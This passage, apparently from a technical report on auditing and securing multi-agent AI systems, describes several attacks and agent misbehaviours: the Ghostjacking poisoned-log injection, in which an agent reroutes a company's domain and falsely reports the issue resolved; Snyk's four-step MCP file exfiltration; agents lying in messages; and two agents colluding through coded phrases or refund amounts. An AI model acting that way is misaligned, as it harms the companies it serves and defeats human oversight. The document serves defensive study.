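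Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that injecting an error into an agent's run can leave traces that reveal where the error is. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 read the runs and scored 58.8%. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

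Natural failures contain fewer such clues. On a second benchmark, a simple classifier that saw one turn at a time found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of the mistakes agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural mistakes, though the benchmark included only 55. A company choosing a tool to analyse its logs should therefore test it on its own past incidents. Even then, the investigator should use replay to test any step the tool flags. Luo and colleagues have not yet shown that correcting the steps their method identifies makes failed tasks succeed.

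### What a model's reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator will look there for a motive. Automated investigators rely heavily on this reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game runs, the accuracy of three investigator models fell by 42 to 46 percentage points.

The reasoning in the log records what the model wrote before an action, but something else may have caused the action. The text-game runs are a useful example because the researchers know the cause. In one run, the benchmark's creators added an instruction to the agent's prompt to produce an error. The agent then wrote in its reasoning that a book was ready to be placed, although an earlier step had noted that the book was not there. Someone reading that reasoning would conclude that the agent had lost track of the book.

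In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may disclose more, but an investigator cannot assume that the logged reasoning is complete.

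If the travel agent wrote that "the finance desk has confirmed a new card", the investigator can search for those words and find the planted line. That sentence is a good lead, but comparing what the agent does with and without the line gives better evidence of what caused the refund. Even if the agent had written that the customer asked for another card, the comparison would still point to the planted white text. The investigator also shouldn't treat the agent's reasoning as proof that the company authorised an action, because the log records the monitor's decision separately.

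### When the investigator is also an agent

A company that logs thousands of entries a day will want an agent to read them. Those entries contain text from strangers, so a prompt injection in the log can reach the agent even if it never reads the company's mail. The blocked calls that David C recommends reviewing are especially likely to contain hostile text.

Tenet, an Israeli security start-up, demonstrated an attack it called "Ghostjacking" at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how it works against companies that use Cloudflare, a website protection service. The attacker sends a request containing instructions for an AI agent, and the firewall blocks the request but logs it word for word. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent follows the instructions,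 points the company's web address at a server the attacker controls, and reports the problem as resolved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, this could let the attacker quietly reroute the company's web traffic and email.

Tenet reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so it has an interest in striking results, but the weakness it describes doesn't depend on the exact rate. It also reports similar attacks through Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect software errors. In the Sentry case, one agent passed a planted fix to a coding agent as its own recommendation, and the coding agent trusted it and ran the attacker's code.

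In the Cloudflare attack, the firewall blocked the original request before it reached the website. The harm came from an agent that could both read the log and change the company's settings. The travel company should therefore give its log-reading agent no tool that changes anything or sends data out, and let a person act on its findings. The harness should also label log text as untrusted, as it does customers' emails. Planted text could still mislead the agent into reporting that all is well, so a person should also read a sample of the entries.

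### Personal data and the duty to keep records

Even an honest reader of the log may see more than they should. Customers' emails may contain passport numbers, medical reasons for cancelling and complaints about relatives, and tool calls can contain passwords and access keys. Because the log collects all of this in one place, it may be a more valuable target than the booking system. The harness should leave passwords and keys out of the log and record only which credential the agent used.

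EU data protection law lets a company keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. The EU AI Act, however, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

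The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that refunds plane tickets probably falls outside both groups. The travel company would then have no duty under the Act to keep these logs, but data protection law would still limit what it may keep.

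The Singapore Consensus includes auditability and traceable identity among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The company still has to decide how much detail to record for each kind of action. Goli suggests requiring stronger evidence for agents that move money or change records than for those that summarise public documents. On that basis, the travel company could keep the full context of every refund for as long as a customer or bank can dispute it, and delete the context of a question about baggage within days.

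A company can delete the text of an email without breaking a tamper-evident log if the chain holds only the text's hash and the text is stored elsewhere. But a hash of something short is easy to reverse by guessing. Suppose the log shows the last four digits of a 16-digit card number and the first six identify the bank. The built-in check digit leaves about 100,000 possible numbers, which a computer can hash in well under a second. The harness should add a long random value to each text before hashing it, store that value with the text and delete both together.

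Once the bank's complaint arrives, the investigator has to suspend the scheduled deletion of the records for booking 5120 and any related emails. The rest of the log can expire on schedule.

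## Verifying systems of several agents

The refund on booking 5120 passed through two agents. Suppose one team had proved that the service agent never requests more than the ticket cost, and another had proved that the payments agent pays only requests from an authenticated partner. Both properties would have held when $180 went to card 7702, because neither restricts which card receives the refund. Each team may have assumed that the other checked the card.

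### Two servers that leak a file together

*Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), from the security company Snyk, demonstrates such a failure with a single agent and two tool servers. Snyk's researchers connected the agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, to both servers through MCP. One server, from Anthropic, fetches web pages. The other, a community project, converts web pages and local files to simply formatted text. The attack has four steps.

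1. The user asks the agent to fetch a web page that the attacker controls.
2. The page contains a hidden paragraph, which enters the model's context with everything else.
3. Following that paragraph, the model asks the file server for the computer's list of user accounts.
4. The model adds the list to a web address on the attacker's machine and asks the fetch server to load that address.

Every call was well-formed, and both servers performed their normal functions. Snyk did consider it a flaw that the file server could open any file, and the project's maintainer accepted a fix in May 2025. Limiting which files the server can open reduces what an attacker can steal, but the two servers together still provide all three of Willison's capabilities and can leak any private file within that limit.

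In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case to ask who should have prevented the leak. The developer of the fetch server controls network access, the developer of the file server controls file conversion, the host picks the tools, and the user interface may prompt for consent. None of these four parties is responsible for the missing rule, which is that text from the network must not trigger a file read followed by an outgoing message.

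### How the number of states multiplies

A model checker could look for such failures by exploring the whole system, but each added agent multiplies the number of joint states. Six agents with ten states each have a million joint states, and twelve have a trillion.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reports how quickly the number of states grows in a model of agents that share memory. A checker explored all 9.3 million states for two agents and three operations in 38 seconds. With three agents and six operations, it had explored more than 150 million states after ten minutes and had not finished. At the speed of the smaller run, a trillion states would take about 47 days, if the computer had enough memory.

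Dantas and colleagues point out that, with every known method, the time needed to check agents running side by side can grow exponentially with their number. They add that no general method can answer some questions, such as whether a group of agents could together force a particular outcome when each remembers everything it has observed but cannot observe the others' internal states. These conditions are realistic for language models. The two multi-agent verification studies in their survey avoided these difficulties by treating the whole system as one process.

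Engineers can reduce the work with assume-guarantee contracts, which Dantas and colleagues recommend for further research. Each agent's developers state what the agent guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For the travel company, the contracts might include these two lines:

- The payments agent guarantees to pay the card named in the request, assuming that this is the card on file.
- The service agent's harness guarantees that every refund request names the card on file.

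Engineers can now check each agent alone, then check that every assumption matches a guarantee. If the second line were missing, the payments agent's assumption would have no matching guarantee, and the company would find the gap before a customer did. The reasoning must not be circular, as it would be if each agent compared cards only when the other had failed to.

### AgentThread: from protocol text to a failing test

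Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread, a tool that checks agent protocols for gaps of this kind. They applied it to MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol, which is for coding agents. The tool works in six steps.

1. People collect each protocol's specification, message formats and software kits.
2. A partly automated program extracts the clauses that affect security. It records whom each clause applies to, where it comes from, and whether it is a requirement, a recommendation or an option.
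3. The program and a person turn the clauses into typed records of two main kinds. An action record states who acts, under what conditions and what changes. A property record states what must always hold. Validators reject records whose source text is not in the document.
4. A compiler translates the records into TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. If a clause has two possible readings, the TLA+ model includes both.
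5. A model checker called TLC searches for a sequence of at most 12 operations that breaks a property.
6. If the real software can carry out that sequence, hand-written code replays it there and tests whether the property fails again.

The attacker in the TLA+ model can plant instructions in tool results and messages, lie about an agent's capabilities and expand authority as agents delegate it. AgentThread doesn't model how a language model responds to text. A counterexample therefore shows that the protocol permits a harmful sequence, but not how often a real agent would carry it out.

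For each protocol, the researchers considered 11 checks, such as whether it requires explicit consent and a complete audit record. Of the 55 combinations of protocol and check, ten did not apply, ten passed and 35 failed. No protocol passed every check that applied to it. The researchers also ran 80 tests on real software kits and servers. Some reproduced the bad behaviour, while others only confirmed that the software lacked a function to prevent it. It is unclear how many of the 35 findings were confirmed in software, because one table marks 12 and another implies about 20.

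They then modelled eight combinations of two protocols, or of two systems using the same protocol, leaving out larger combinations because these would have too many states. Of 43 security properties, 30 failed in these combined models. The case closest to the travel company joins MCP to A2A. Text from an MCP tool enters an agent that gives work to others through A2A. TLC found a sequence in which the text makes that agent give another one more authority than it was granted, and neither protocol's audit record covers the whole sequence. The failure occurs because MCP lets the text in and A2A sets no limit on the authority.

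These 30 failures are less certain than faults found in running software, because the researchers tested only two of the eight combinations outside the model. The figure of 30 out of 43 also does not measure how often real systems fail, because the researchers chose the properties. The 13 properties that held might still fail in a longer sequence or a larger system.

### Broken requirements and missing recommendations

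Zheng and colleagues classify each failed check by what the specification required, because a check can fail even when no one broke the protocol's rules.

| What the specification contains | What a failure means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement ("must") | The software breaks the protocol | MCP requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but its official software kit passed on five planted instructions unchanged |
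| A recommendation ("should") | A recommended protection is missing | MCP recommends limiting how long a credential lasts, but a session can close and leave its credential valid |
| Nothing | The protocol has a design gap | A2A does not limit how much authority an agent can pass on |

The developers of a software kit can fix its failure to meet a protocol requirement, but a gap in the protocol's design needs a change to the protocol or an extra safeguard in each system that uses it.

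The sanitisation requirement is unusual because no known filter can fully meet it, but the kit did no sanitisation at all. Three of MCP's official reference servers also passed planted text through unchanged, which weakens the defence, which the kit's developers might offer, that the duty falls on whoever builds a server with it.

### Protections that nobody owns

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was responsible for each protection in four of the protocols and whether the software enforced it. They found 32 gaps. In 18, the specification named someone responsible but the software kit had no way to enforce the protection. The only security protection with both someone responsible and working enforcement was the Agent Network Protocol's check of an agent's identity.

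No protocol assigned responsibility for text that arrives through one protocol and causes an action through another. MCP's maintainers do not control what an A2A agent does with a tool result, and A2A's maintainers do not control where a message's content came from. The code that decides whether the text leads to an action is usually in the program that joins the two protocols, which neither specification covers. A researcher who finds a flaw in how the protocols interact may have nobody to report it to, because each maintainer can correctly say that their own protocol works as intended.

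The harness of the travel company's service agent joins the two protocols, so the company has to write and enforce the rule itself. It can enforce the rule with labels on data if the labels stay attached when a value passes from an MCP result into an A2A message. If another firm runs the payments agent, the two firms should agree in writing which of them compares the cards.

### A refund request with its own evidence

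Even with that agreement, the payments agent has only the service agent's account of what happened earlier. Suppose the service agent asks it to refund $120 on order 81 and states that Alice, a manager, has approved refunds of up to $200 on that order. A login or digital signature shows who sent the request, but not whether the statement is true.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, in which a claim counts as proven only if a party other than the sending agent recorded the evidence. A separate program, the signer, holds the signing keys and keeps a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot write to.

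1. The service agent asks for a grant, a limited permission to request refunds on order 81 of up to $200 each for the next hour.
2. The signer asks Alice and records her answer.
3. If she approves, the signer signs a grant with exactly those terms.
4. The service agent writes its $120 request and attaches the grant and the records of Alice's approval. The signer signs the whole message.
5. Before the payments agent's model reads the message, ordinary code checks the signatures, confirms that the records are in the log, compares the request with the grant and rejects repeated messages.

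The code marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. If the service agent reports that it ran a check but nobody else recorded the result, the claim stays unproven, however confident the wording. If someone has altered a record, the claim fails and the code rejects the message. In Ghosh's example, a request for $500 also fails, because the grant allows at most $200.

An approval record alone is not enough, because agents choose the names of their calls. An agent could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", have Alice approve it, and present her approval as permission for a refund. The checking code therefore requires three linked records: the proposed call, the request for approval and Alice's answer. It can also check that the approval covers the current request. Ghosh added this check after an early version accepted a $5 approval for a $50 refund.

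### Delegated authority that can only narrow

The service agent may pass part of its authority to another agent if the grant allows delegation. Suppose Alice's grant permits refunds of up to $200 each on order 81 until 18:00. The signer would treat these requests for a new grant as follows.

| New grant | Signer's decision |
|---|---|
| Up to $150, order 81, until 17:30 | Allowed |
| Up to $250, order 81, until 17:30 | Refused, because the amount is higher |
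| Up to $150, any order, until 17:30 | Refused, because the limit on the order is missing |
| Up to $150, order 81, until 19:00 | Refused, because it lasts longer |

Ghosh proves that authority cannot grow along such a chain. For a grant with limits *C*, let *S*(*C*) be the set of requests that meet every limit. The next grant, with limits *C*′, is valid only if each limit in *C* follows from some limit in *C*′ on the same field. A request that meets all of *C*′ therefore meets all of *C*, so *S*(*C*′) ⊆ *S*(*C*). The same argument applies to each further grant, so the last agent can request only what Alice approved. The receiving code checks the whole chain again, in case the signer made a mistake.

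Signers must not issue an original grant for longer than 24 hours, because nobody can withdraw one early. A grant limits each request but not the total across requests, so the payment system still needs its running total. Ghosh suggests adding a unique request number to the approved terms if Alice means to approve only one refund.

### Ten accepted lies out of 712

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages from real runs of its software. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, altered records, expired grants and repeated messages.

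| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 |
| The sender's signature, the destination and repeated messages | 682 |
| Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed payment permissions | 504 |
| All three of the added checks together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

Plain A2A accepted every lie because it cannot check what a message claims. The figures between the top and bottom rows come from models of existing systems that Ghosh built from their specifications. Three of those systems combined still accepted more than half the lies, because none links a specific claim to records that someone else wrote.

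All ten lies that Proof-Carrying Messages accepted relied on genuine records that were out of date. In five, the sender cited software tests that had passed, although the code had since changed and the tests now failed. In the other five, the sender cited an old version of a file. The travel company could face the same problem if Alice approved a refund at noon and the customer boarded her flight at two. The payments agent can refuse old evidence, but for a fact such as whether the customer has flown, it is safer for the agent to check the booking directly.

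Of the remaining 702 lies, the checking code rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. The 76 are harmless only if the payments agent does not act on unproven claims. The system also rejected two of 83 honest messages. In both, an agent had reached a website but received a "not found" error.

Ghosh designed the protocol, the lies and the models of competing systems, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison independently. The system missed two of the four targets set before the tests: accepting no lies and proving at least 99% of honest claims. In the first full run it accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then corrected the protocol and added messages to test the corrections, so the later result of ten lies accepted out of 712 may understate how often the system would accept lies that nobody has thought of yet. The delays are modest, at about one millisecond to check a message and roughly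 one second for the log to make new evidence available.

The trusted base includes the signer and the programs that run tools and report their results to the signer. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log records. The travel company should therefore run the signer on a separate machine that the agent cannot control. If another firm runs the payments agent, that firm must also trust the travel company's signer, or the two firms can agree on an outside party to run the signer.

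### Agents that act on old information

Stale information can cause harm even if nobody lies. Khan describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds writing a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the customer changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books 14 June, although every part of the system worked as designed.

Khan defines four concurrency errors, which arise when agents' actions overlap in time. The examples here are for the travel company.

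| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent books a flight using a date that another agent has changed since it was read |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a refund tool, but the company removes the tool before the call |
| Causal cascade | One agent withdraws its plan, but another agent's work based on the plan remains |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent requests a cancellation and then a refund, but the refund happens first |

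Stale generation occurs when agent A reads a record at time *r*, agent B changes it at time *w*, and A finishes its operation at time *f*, where *r* < *w* < *f* and the value B wrote differs from the value A read. Giving A a consistent copy of all records at time *r* does not prevent this, because the copy can become outdated before A finishes. The system has to check the record again at time *f* or stop B from changing it between *r* and *f*.

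Databases have used both remedies for decades. With locking, an agent reserves a record before reading it, and others must wait. With validation, agents work freely, but the system rejects an operation if anything the agent read has since changed, and the agent has to redo it. In Khan's tests, locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected system with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Validation added about 8% on one workload. Either remedy has to act before a booking reaches the airline, because rejecting the operation afterwards does not cancel the ticket.

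Tool calls can take effect out of order even when an agent works alone. LangGraph, a widely used kit for building agents, runs all the tool calls in a model's reply at the same time. Khan gave three models a task with five steps that had to happen in order, using simulated tools. GPT-4o mini put several calls in one reply in all 30 runs, and their effects happened in the wrong order in 22 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by making one call at a time. Running the calls within each batch one at a time removed every reordering.

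The harness's conversation record always showed the calls in the intended order, even when they had taken effect in a different order. If the travel company's refund went out before a cancellation that then failed, the conversation record would not show that order, but the payment system's log might.

### What Khan proved

Khan completed 274 proof steps in Verus, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about programs written in Rust. The results cover different errors under different conditions.

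- **Detection.** Programs that examine a recorded run report stale generation, phantom tools and reordering exactly when the run meets the formal definition. The detector for causal cascades uses a broader definition, so it catches every cascade that leaves its mark on the record but also flags some harmless runs.
- **Prevention of stale generation.** Locking and strict validation always prevent it. A looser form of validation does so only if every operation writes something. In one test of this form, 3% of runs contained a stale read that raised no error.
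- **Prevention of the other errors.** Further programs prevent causal cascades, reordering and phantom tools. Khan tested the cascade program on recorded sessions from three language models. In 120 of these, one agent withdrew a plan that another had used. The program prevented the error in all 120, and an unprotected version prevented it in none.

The proofs assume that Verus and its solver are correct, that different names stay distinct when the model represents them as numbers, and that the programming language's locks work. They treat each step that starts or finishes an operation as indivisible. They exclude hostile agents and do not show that an agent's output is right. A program can therefore stop the travel agent from using an outdated date, but the agent can still misread the current one.

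The proofs also do not show how much a stale read matters. When Khan gave agents the current value instead, between 0% and 100% of them changed their decision, depending on their role. It is unclear how common these errors are in real systems. In tests based on published example programs, stale generation appeared in none of the 500 runs where agents shared no records, but in 90 of the 100 where they worked from a shared record. Khan also reproduced a related error in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

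### Harm that passes every message check

A truthful, current and properly authorised message can still cause harm. Suppose an attacker plants text that leads the service agent to request a $120 refund on order 81, although the customer still wants to travel. Alice has approved refunds on that order, the amount is within the limit, and every record is genuine. Ghosh states that Proof-Carrying Messages cannot make an agent's intentions trustworthy, so a misled agent can still request anything its grants allow. The company can reduce the harm by narrowing grants or requiring the confirmation link suggested earlier.

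The sender also chooses which records to attach. It can prove that Alice approved a refund while leaving out her later message withdrawing the approval. The payments agent can rule this out only by checking a source that the sender does not control.

Two agents could also cooperate against the company's interests through ordinary language. Suppose the service agent adds "the customer was very patient" to some requests, and the payments agent has come to treat that phrase as a signal to skip a check. The message's signature would be valid, and the sentence might be true. A filter would find no instruction to remove, and someone reading the log would see only a polite remark. Dantas and colleagues consider collusion between agents a neglected problem. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems they compared, only one covered systems of several agents even in part.

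The company can make it harder for the agents to send each other hidden signals by limiting their messages to fixed fields. But a refund amount in whole cents up to $200 has 20,000 possible values, so it can carry about 14 bits of information. An agent could use the last two digits as a code. If the payment program calculates the refund from the booking, the agent can't choose the amount.

The company can also limit and check outcomes without relying on what the agents tell each other. For instance, the payment system could cap the day's total refunds across all agents, and a clerk could review a random sample of bookings without seeing the agents' messages. If the agents grant far more refunds than the clerk would on the same bookings, the company has reason to investigate, even if every message passed its checks.
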